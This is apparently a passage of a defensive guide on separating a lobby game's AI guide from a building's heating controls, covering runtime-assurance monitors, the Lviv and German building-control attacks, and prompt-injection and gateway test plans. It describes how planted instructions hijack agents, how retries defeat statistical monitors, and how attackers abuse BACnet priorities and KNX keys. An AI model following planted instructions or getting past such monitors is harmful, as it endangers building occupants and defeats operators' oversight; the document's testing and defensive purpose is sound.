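| The fire system releases its command | empty | off | on | off |
| The operator releases the stop | empty | empty | on | on |
| The agent releases its command | empty | empty | empty | off |

In the fifth row, the agent's old command restarts the fan, perhaps hours after the fresh air was needed. If an attacker sent that command, someone also has to clear the lower slot, because the operator's stop overrode the command without removing it.

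The priorities rank commands but don't establish who sent them. The sender chooses the level, and according to Beckhoff's page, any client can release a slot by writing NULL to it. An attacker on the network can therefore write at level 1 and outrank the fire system at level 2, or clear level 8 and restart a fan that a technician is repairing. A BACnet command isn't a safe way to keep the fan off, so the technician should switch off its power at an isolating switch and padlock the switch.

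Among non-malicious programs, the priority levels work only if everyone uses them consistently. Beckhoff software puts plant safety at level 3 by default, although Beckhoff's list of BACnet levels puts critical equipment at level 5. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* says a new command needs a priority equal to or higher than the current one, so an agent that shares level 8 with the operators could replace their commands. The command gateway should always write at one low-priority level that nobody else uses, and the agent should never be able to choose the level.

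### When a stop is independent

If a faulty agent has queued 600 commands and the program sends two a second, a stop command added to the end of the queue waits five minutes. Moving the stop command to the front shortens the wait, but works only while the program is running. A separate stop program can still work if the first program crashes, though an attacker with full control of the computer can disable both. A stop program on another computer may still need the same network cable.

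A safety stop's independence depends on its sensors as much as its software. If a boiler's cut-out shared the controller's temperature sensor, and that sensor wrongly read 60 °C while the water boiled, neither would shut off the burner. An owner can check whether a stop is independent by listing everything it needs to work and crossing off whatever the faulty command could also affect. A switch beside the boiler that cuts the burner's power usually passes this test.

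The owner also has to decide what should happen after the stop. Stopping the heating in January is safe for an hour but not for a week. Stopping smoke extraction during a fire could be dangerous immediately, so the fire panel needs to be able to override an ordinary fan stop.

### The Simplex design

Some owners may want an agent to run equipment continuously, for instance by choosing valve positions that save energy. Each small change may look harmless while the room slowly overheats. The Simplex design pairs a complex controller that performs well but hasn't been fully verified with a simple, verified safety controller. A decision module monitors the physical result and switches to the safety controller near a set limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that avoids crashes into the ground by having the safety controller perform a fixed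 roll and pull.

In the office, the complex controller could be an agent, and the safety controller could be the simple valve formula with a setpoint of 21 °C. The switch has to happen early enough for the safety controller to keep the system within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method for deciding when to switch. Engineers work out the states from which the safety controller can still keep the system within its limits, taking the equipment's inertia into account. They then subtract a margin for how far the state can change between two checks.

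Suppose the room must never exceed 26 °C. The radiators stay hot after the valve closes and add another 0.5 °C. The room warms by at most 2 °C an hour, and the module checks it every 15 minutes, or 0.25 hours:

switching temperature = 26 − 0.5 − (2 × 0.25) = 25 °C

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the equipment is left unprotected if an operating-system fault crashes either the safety controller or the decision module. Early versions ran all three parts as ordinary software, according to *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012). A later version moved the safety controller and the decision module to a separate chip.

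Mohan and colleagues used that separation against malware. Their chip also measured how long the main controller's code took to run, since control code usually takes almost the same time in every cycle. On a prototype that balanced a pendulum, the chip detected timing changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. This timing check wouldn't suit a language model, whose response times vary widely, but it might suit the small controller that operates a valve.

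Researchers have recently tried Simplex with learned controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes tests on a path-following robot, first in simulation and then on physical hardware. The system stayed safe under injected faults. However, the complex controller can act freely only in conditions from which engineers have shown that the safety controller can recover, so a cautious proof leads to frequent switching to the safety controller.

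*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such designs to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning instead of broken hardware. Room heating is probably one of the easier cases, because the module only has to compare a temperature with a limit. There is no equally simple limit for an agent that edits maintenance records.

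### Repeated attempts and false readings

Some decision modules judge each proposed action with a statistical test, and repeated attempts can defeat them. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper, consider a test that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If the errors are independent and the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, the chance of success is:

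after 10 proposals: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

after 50 proposals: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Even an agent that isn't hostile can get an unsafe command past the module, because many planners try again after a rejection. The paper's remedy is for the module to work out the whole set of safe actions independently of the agent's proposals, and to limit the chance that the set contains even one unsafe action. The agent must also have no other route to the equipment.

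Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any such module. Suppose a sensor is stuck at 21 °C, and the room may actually be at 21 °C or 27 °C. Heating is acceptable only at 21 °C, but the module receives identical readings in both cases. If it may wrongly allow heating in the hot room at most 5% of the time, it can also allow heating in the normal room at most 5% of the time. A second thermometer can solve this by distinguishing the two cases, which no rule can do from the stuck sensor's readings alone.

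### Lviv: heating that stopped

Most interlocks make equipment safe by switching it off, so they give little protection against an attacker who wants it off. The attacker may even trigger an interlock deliberately. If a false command overheats the boiler until its cut-out trips, the building loses its heating until someone presses the reset button.

In January 2024, attackers disrupted the district heating in Lviv, Ukraine. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) presents the security company Dragos's account, which draws on information from Ukraine's security service. The attackers may have entered through a router the previous April. On 22 January, they began sending commands to the heating controllers over Modbus, an old industrial protocol that doesn't authenticate senders. They replaced the controllers' internal software with an older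 version that lacked the monitoring the heating company used, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment. They also made the controllers report false measurements, and SecurityWeek says these showed hot water when it wasn't hot.

A high-limit cut-out couldn't have helped, because nothing overheated. A Simplex module that relied on the same false measurements wouldn't have detected a problem either.

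Accounts differ on the scale and length of the outage. Dragos reports that the company supplied over 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to recover. LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) reports that on the day of the attack the city council counted 324 heating points shut down and 175 already running again. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* quotes the security service as saying that more than 600 households lost heating and that the company quickly restored it.

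The tool is also in dispute. Dragos believes the attackers used FrostyGoop, a program that sends Modbus commands. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A calmer look at the Lviv incident*, from a company that sells network security, summarises objections published under the name SCADASEC. The objections are that the controllers mainly read heat meters, that an address found with the malware pointed to Romania, and that full service returned within 13 hours. The council's figures support a shorter disruption than Dragos reports, but they don't show which program the attackers used.

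### Germany: devices that locked out their owner

In 2021, attackers locked an engineering firm out of the controls it had installed in a German office building. The devices used KNX, a building-automation standard common in Europe. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that the attackers got in through a connection left open to the internet and erased the programming from three-quarters of the devices. They then locked the firm out by setting a BCU key, a password meant to prevent unwanted changes. Staff had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

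The building also lost its heating, ventilation and shutters. Eberstaller, in *House of Br1cks*, adds that a dentist's equipment failed because there was no compressed air. The manufacturers advised replacing the devices, at a cost of more than $100,000. Eberstaller's employer, Limes Security, looked for the key instead. It has 4 bytes, and the devices could check about 10 guesses a second:

2³² keys / 10 per second ≈ 429 million seconds, or 13.6 years to try them all

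Brandstetter and Reisinger had written in *(in)security in building automation*, an earlier paper from Limes, that an attacker could guess such a key in a reasonable time. At this speed, that would have taken unusual luck. The firm had sent Limes four devices. Two blocked attempts to read their memory, but the investigators then read the contents of a third, which had an unprotected memory chip. They used the contents to make a short list of possible keys, found the right one in 45 minutes, and learned that it worked on all four devices. The firm still had copies of the devices' programs, so it got the building running again within 30 minutes of entering the key. By then, staff had been operating the building by hand for several weeks.

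Someone working on another locked KNX system reports, in a forum thread titled *Objekt mit 12 Linien 300 Geräten angegriffen*, that the same method couldn't work on its devices. ABB's *Setting the BCU key by a Cyber Attack* says owners can easily avoid these attacks by never exposing an installation directly to the internet. Eberstaller also advises owners to set the key themselves. They need to keep a safe copy, because losing the key can also lock them out.

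Neither the Lviv attack nor the German one involved an AI agent or a game. An agent or attacker with a direct route to the controllers might be able to replace their software and set a KNX password, but an agent confined to the gateway's setpoints couldn't do either.

### How long the building stays warm

When the heating stops, a building loses heat faster the bigger the difference between inside and outside. If the outside temperature stays constant, the inside temperature after t hours is:

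T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out)e^(−t/τ)

T_out is the outside temperature and T_0 the inside temperature at the start. The time constant τ describes how slowly the building cools. After τ hours, about 37% of the original difference remains. Suppose it is 21 °C inside and −5 °C outside, and τ is 50 hours:

T(t) = −5 + 26e^(−t/50)

| Hours without heating | Inside temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 °C |
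| 2 | 20.0 °C |
| 10.7 | 16.0 °C |
| 14 | 14.7 °C |
| 24 | 11.1 °C |
| 48 | 5.0 °C |

The disagreement about Lviv would matter a good deal for this building. The building would cool to about 15 °C after 13 hours and close to 5 °C after two days, when pipes in exposed corners may be at risk of freezing.

The value of τ is an assumption, but an owner can estimate it on a cold night by switching the heating off for a few hours. If the building falls from 21 °C to 19 °C in four hours while it is −5 °C outside:

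τ = 4 / ln(26/24) ≈ 50 hours

Sunshine, people and computers slow the cooling, while wind and open doors speed it up. A draughty building with a τ of 20 hours would reach 16 °C in only 4.3 hours, so it's worth measuring τ.

If the owner sets 16 °C as the lowest acceptable temperature, detection and recovery together must take less than 10.7 hours. An alarm set at 20 °C sounds after about two hours. If someone then takes two hours to arrive and four to restore the heating by hand, the total is eight hours, and the building will have cooled to about 17 °C. That leaves 2.7 hours for unexpected delays. Without an alarm, an attack at 6 p.m. might go unnoticed until 8 a.m., when the building would already be at 14.7 °C.

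The alarm needs its own thermometer because the controllers' readings can be false, as they were in Lviv. It also needs its own way of reaching someone, such as a mobile connection.

### Recovering by hand

The first step is to disconnect the heating network from the lobby, the office and the internet so that the attacker can't undo each repair. If the installer fitted manual switches on the boiler and pump control panels, someone can then use them to start the equipment. Manual mode should bypass the building's controllers but never the high-limit cut-out.

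The room valves may take longer. If the building has 60 and opening each by hand takes five minutes, one person needs:

60 × 5 minutes = 5 hours

That is more than the four hours allowed, so the owner needs a second person or valves that open when they lose power. Such valves could overheat some rooms, but people can open windows while the engineers work.

Before reconnecting the controllers, an engineer should check their software versions, passwords and schedules, and clear any leftover commands from all 16 BACnet slots. The checks require copies of every controller's program and settings, stored where an attacker on the network can't reach them. The engineer should reconnect the agent last, if at all.

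CISA and its partners advise owners to ensure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. They want incident plans to explain how to bypass or replace the AI system, and they warn that operators who depend on it may lose the skill to run equipment without it. The owner can test manual control in mild weather by having the caretaker disconnect the network and run the heating by hand. If that takes six hours instead of four, the plan uses ten of the 10.7 hours, and the owner needs more people or an earlier alarm before winter.

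## How can an owner test the separation, and what do the tests prove?

A heating drill on a mild day shows whether the caretaker can run the building by hand. The owner also needs to know whether someone in the lobby could reach the heating. The owner can't determine this from a network diagram, which probably won't show a forgotten account or a second network card.

A test plan for the office could have six parts. The tester should write down the expected result of each one beforehand.

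| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every path to the equipment | Each path has a test and a person in charge of it | Dated list, flow table, permissions of each account | Any new device, account, tool or supplier |
| Try connections from the guide's enclosure | Only permitted messages arrive | Log of attempts, recording of traffic on the heating side | A change to the firewall, enclosure or lobby computer |
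| Place decoy devices | They receive nothing except the tester's own checks | Decoy logs | A change of network or addresses |
| Plant harmless instructions | The guide ignores them | Exact text, model version, conversation, gateway log | A new model, prompt, memory or tool |
| Send forbidden requests to the gateway | It refuses and the setpoint stays the same | Requests, decisions, setpoints read from the controller | New gateway software, rules or rooms |
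| Trip the interlocks on a bench | The equipment stops although its controller still commands it to run | Trip point, delay, final state, wiring | Replacing or rewiring the equipment |

Tests on the live network should take place outside working hours, with the heating contractor present. Malformed messages crashed some devices in the Lucerne installation, so the tester should send such messages only to devices on a test bench. On the live network, the tester should send test commands only to a spare controller.

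### Paths, connections and decoys

The tester can list everything the guide can write to, such as the gateway, the screen and its own stored memory, then find out who or what reads each of them. The tester should also work backwards from the valve in meeting room 4 through its controller, the supervisory server, every account that can log in to either, and the people who use those accounts. Of the office's four paths, a search from the guide is most likely to miss the shared cloud account.

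For the connection test, the tester runs a small program inside the guide's virtual machine, with the guide's permissions. The program tries to contact each controller, the supervisory server, the supplier's cloud service and an ordinary website. The tester also searches for tokens in every file and setting that the guide can read. Repeating the connection attempts from the lobby computer itself shows what an attacker could reach after escaping from the virtual machine.

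A test program can report a failure even though its command arrived and opened a valve. BACnet/IP sends commands without first setting up a connection, so a badly configured firewall could let a command through and block only the reply. Someone should therefore record the traffic on the heating side, and check that the recording works by sending a message from a permitted computer and finding it in the file.

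The owner could put a decoy on the lobby network, such as a small computer that answers to the name "Boiler 1" but controls nothing. Legitimate programs have no reason to contact it, so almost any message it receives is worth investigating. A second decoy in the heating zone can reveal messages that have crossed the firewall. It will also receive routine Who-Is broadcasts from the supervisory server, so its alarm should respond only to messages sent directly to it. A fake access token in the guide's files can reveal theft if the gateway raises an alarm whenever someone tries to use it.

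An attacker who already knows a real controller's address may never touch a decoy, so a lack of alarms is only weak evidence that no one has crossed the separation. The owner should send each decoy a test message once a month to confirm that its alarm still works.

### Planted instructions and forbidden requests

The tester plants instructions wherever a stranger could leave text, for example on a sign in the game, in a character's name and in a maintenance note. Each instruction tells the guide to request 22 °C in a different nonexistent room. If the maintenance note names room 902, a request for that room in the gateway's log shows that the guide followed the note. The gateway refuses the request because room 902 isn't in its table, so the heating doesn't change. Each conversation should continue for several turns after the guide reads the text, because an attacker can write an instruction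 that takes effect later.

The results should include a separate figure for each kind of harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five malicious tasks that attackers tried to make an agent carry out. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates varied widely by task. The consequences also varied, from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious program. For the guide, showing a false temperature on the screen and leaking a token shouldn't be averaged together.

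To test the gateway, the tester tries values on both sides of each limit. These include requests for 24 °C and 24.5 °C, a change of 0.5 °C and one of 1 °C, and a second change after 14 minutes and again after 16. Other requests name a room outside the table, arrive 31 seconds late, or contain an extra sentence. The tester should also send two valid requests at once when the building-wide limit has room for only one, and unplug a controller to see whether the gateway refuses. After each request, the tester reads the setpoint from the controller, because a faulty gateway could log a refusal and still send the command.

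The gateway contains no language model, so the same request under the same conditions should always get the same answer. An owner therefore learns much more from sending 300 different requests than from sending one request 300 times.

A hobbyist can test a Home Assistant token by creating a dummy switch that the game has no reason to use. If a program using the game's token can turn on the switch, the token is too broad.

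### Interlocks on a bench

A technician can test a boiler's cut-out on a bench by heating its sensor while a controller keeps commanding a dummy burner to run. Nobody should test it by trying to overheat the building's real boiler over the network. Singh and colleagues recommend recording what triggered the stop, how long the relay took, and the final state of the equipment under load. The load matters because contacts that open easily at a tiny test current may stick at the current of a real burner circuit. A heating engineer still has to check the cut-out in the building, since its sensor may have come loose from the pipe.

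Every result should include the software versions and settings used. Singh and colleagues give the example of a complete set of force measurements that can't support a safety claim because the calibration file is missing. They also warn that someone can create false confidence by corrupting a test's evidence, even if nothing escapes during the test. The lobby computer should therefore be unable to edit the results, and the owner should keep the failed runs too.

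### What 300 clean trials mean

Suppose the tester plants 300 instructions and the guide follows none of them. If each trial has the same independent chance p of failing, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

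p ≈ 3/n = 3/300 = 1%

A guide that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row about once in 20 such tests. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails and the supplier changes the guide, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different guide.

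Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects they haven't seen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. The guide's tester faces similar questions. If the gateway's log was off, 300 trials without a recorded failure are no evidence that the separation works. If the 300 texts were small variations on one trick, they amount to little more than a single test.

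Willison (2026) describes a larger test, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. By the rule above, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%, but only for attempts like these. Willison was impressed but still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

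### Attackers who learn from refusals

The 3/n rule holds only if the failure rate is fixed, but a visitor who reads the guide's refusal, changes the wording and tries again may have a better chance each time. The tester's texts also contain only tricks the tester thought of, and an attacker can look for others.

CAISI measured how much this can matter in an experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know the lobby's simulation in detail.

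The calculation can also overestimate the danger, because some targets resist nearly every attempt. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 99%, but The Decoder reports 63%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers complete prevention impossible in general, but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

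Public contests simulate a real attacker more closely than a fixed list of attacks does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models in a contest that Gray Swan hosted. They found at least one successful attack on every model.

A small test can sometimes predict rare failures in ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then tracks how the highest of those probabilities rises with the number of questions. From 900 questions, it forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases involving misuse. In a building, an error of that size could mean ten bad heating requests a year instead of one. The forecasts also depend on which questions the test contains, so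 they don't account for an attacker who invents a new kind of question.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past the guide's enclosure, the firewall and the gateway, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases

Now add a 1% chance of a shared fault that disables all three. The total becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

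The shared fault makes a complete failure 11 times as likely. If the shared fault also disables a fourth layer, adding that layer, with the same independent 10% failure rate, would lower the chance of complete failure only to about 1.01%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to about 0.6% without a new layer. The percentages are invented, but they show why an owner should look for shared faults before buying more equipment.

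If one administrator account controls the virtual machines, the firewall and the gateway, whoever steals its password can turn off all three. The firewall and the gateway may run on the same physical server, or one installer may have entered the same wrong address range everywhere. If the gateway and an alarm take their temperature from one sensor, a false reading can make both respond wrongly. Singh and colleagues give the same warning about shared clocks.

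Language models can also share weaknesses. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A second model that checks visitors' messages may therefore fail on the same text as the guide, especially if the supplier chose a small, cheap model.

To find shared faults, the owner can list the accounts, machines, networks, sensors, clocks and suppliers that each layer depends on. Anything listed under two layers needs attention. The owner can then have the tester log in to a copy of the system with the administrator account and see which protections still work, which should include the boiler's cut-out.

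### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues propose a way to decide how much a set of tests supports a claim. They grade each kind of evidence as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. Strong evidence needs documented measurements that someone else can review. If nobody knows the grade, it counts as Absent. The support for the whole claim can't exceed the lowest grade among the pieces of evidence it depends on:

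support for the claim ≤ lowest grade of any necessary evidence

A piece of evidence is necessary if the argument would fail without it. Singh and colleagues add that nobody may leave out necessary evidence because its grade is inconvenient.

Take the claim that the guide character cannot affect the heating. While visitors can ask it for a warmer room, the claim is simply false. Suppose the owner removes that feature and leaves only the temperature display. The grades might then look like this:

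| What the claim depends on | What the owner has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The network blocks commands from the lobby | Recorded attempts on both sides of the firewall | Strong |
| The tested settings are still in use | A log of changes, but no regular comparison | Moderate |
| Operators don't act on false temperatures | A written rule, but no drill | Weak |
| The cloud account can't change setpoints | The supplier's word, but no test | Unknown, so Absent |

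The claim's grade is Absent, and more firewall tests wouldn't raise it. If the owner tries to change a setpoint with the cloud account and the supplier's service rejects the change, the cloud account's grade could become Strong. The claim's grade would then rise to Weak, and the next useful test would be to show an operator a false temperature during a drill. The guide's enclosure isn't in the table because the tester ran the network test from the lobby computer itself, which assumed the guide had already escaped.

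An owner may need less evidence for a narrower claim. For example, whether the boiler's water stays below a certain temperature whatever the guide does depends on the cut-out, its sensor, its speed and its wiring. If the cut-out shares nothing with the guide or the boiler's controller, the owner can support this claim without measuring how often the guide follows planted instructions.

The grades are judgements, and Singh and colleagues say the rule doesn't give a probability that a system is safe. Even if every grade is Strong, the claim isn't proven, because two parts that work separately may fail together. The rule also gives a claim with one weak support the same result as a claim with five. Its main use is for choosing which test to do next.

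### Test installations for building controls

Few owners can let a tester attack the controls of an occupied building. Marek and colleagues describe the Lucerne test installation, which runs real controllers with a simulated building. Small electronic boards read the controllers' outputs, such as valve positions and fan speeds. A Python program calculates room temperatures from these outputs, the weather, and the state of the windows and blinds. The boards then send the results to the controllers as electrical signals, on the wires that would normally connect to sensors. The simulation runs on Home Assistant, the same software that the Minecraft mods connect to.

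The thermal model is deliberately simple because it is meant to produce realistic network traffic and alarms. It wouldn't reliably show how long a particular room takes to overheat. The installation mixes products from different manufacturers, which helps to compare them, but it can't reproduce a building with hundreds of similar controllers.

Before the February 2025 event at which experts found the weaknesses already described, the team wrote a fuzzer, a program that sends slightly wrong messages to find ones that crash a device. It starts with a valid Who-Is request, keeps 8 of the 12 bytes, and fills the other 4 at random. That allows about 4.3 billion different messages. The published example sends 100 of them. In this case the trials really are independent, so if a device survives all 100, the 3/n rule applies:

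3/100 = 3% of 4.3 billion ≈ 129 million messages

Up to about 129 million of the possible messages could still crash the device, and an attacker needs only one. A longer test would lower that upper limit but would still cover only changes to this one type of request.

The event in Lucerne tested devices, not an agent in a game, so it doesn't show how well an office like the one in the example would resist one. Singh and colleagues discuss a similar limit for SWaT, a water-treatment test plant with real controllers. If a program detects attacks there, that gives only Weak support to the claim that it would protect a different plant, whose equipment and attackers may differ. An owner can get more relevant evidence from a small test bench with a spare controller of the building's own type, one valve, and a computer that supplies false temperatures.

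### Monitoring the building in use

A test covers the system only as it was on the day of the test. Between tests, the owner should monitor blocked connections at the firewalls, refusals at the gateway, messages to the decoys, and any setpoint change that doesn't match an entry in the gateway's log or the operators' records. The owner should also check the temperature in a few rooms with a separate thermometer. Each monitor should regularly send a signal that it's working, because otherwise the owner can't tell a broken monitor from one with nothing to report.

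Alarms that are usually wrong soon lose their value. Suppose the supervisory server sends 10,000 commands a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day

With one real attack a year, the manager would see about 3,650 false alarms for each real one. A decoy produces far fewer false alarms, so decoys are a good place to start if nobody has time to study alarms.

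Monitoring can still miss a permitted request from a hijacked guide, an operator's response to a false temperature, or a command inside the supplier's encrypted cloud connection. Penetration tests by Eykholt and colleagues showed that it can also miss an intruder who works through a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues also found that agent systems didn't always log the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it saw in response. Ordinary logs recorded the agent's effects on the computer, usually too late to prevent them. In the office, each visitor's session could have a number that appears in the guide's log, the gateway's decision and the supervisory server's record. An investigator could then trace a setpoint to the conversation that caused it, if the systems' clocks agree. Conversations can contain personal information, so the owner should limit who can read them and how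 long the office keeps them.

Searching old logs can also miss things, as Anthropic's first review of its security tests did.

### When several companies own the parts

The lobby guide may belong to a game studio, the heating controls to the building's owner, and the remote service to the company that supplied the heating. Each can test its own part successfully while the connection between the parts fails. Suppose the cloud company gives every existing account permission to change setpoints and tells its customer, the heating contractor. The contractor may not know that the lobby display uses one of those accounts, and the studio never hears about the change.

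| Party | What it controls | What the building's owner needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Game studio | The guide, its enclosure and its choice of model | Notice before updates, and a record of the guide's requests |
| Model provider | The language model | A fixed version, and notice before it disappears |
| Heating contractor | Controllers, the supervisory server and remote maintenance | A list of accounts, copies of all settings, and help with tests |
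| Cloud company | Remote accounts and commands | A read-only account, login records and written permission to test |

The written permission matters because the cloud company may serve other buildings from the same computers. The tester should use only the owner's account and stop if another customer's data appears.

Eykholt and colleagues note that cloud companies traditionally define which security duties are theirs and which are their customers', but developers of AI agents often leave security to an ambiguously prompted language model or to users who can't fully judge the risk. The researchers want developers to have ready-made sandboxes that don't require expert knowledge. Marek and colleagues want IT staff and building specialists to work together from the start.

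NIST is working with the industry on security profiles for different types of building, to guide owners, designers and manufacturers. The wider project would record a building's systems, connections to outside companies and security levels in a standard format. That could make the list of paths much easier to compile, but NIST describes its part as a multi-year effort.

Until then, the building's owner is probably best placed to coordinate the tests, because the owner has a contract with most of the others and can disconnect the lobby. The owner should name one person who can disconnect the guide at any hour without first asking the studio. That person needs to know which cable to pull and should have tried it at least once. The contracts should require each company to report a suspected break-in within a fixed time. Who pays for damage depends on those contracts and on local law.
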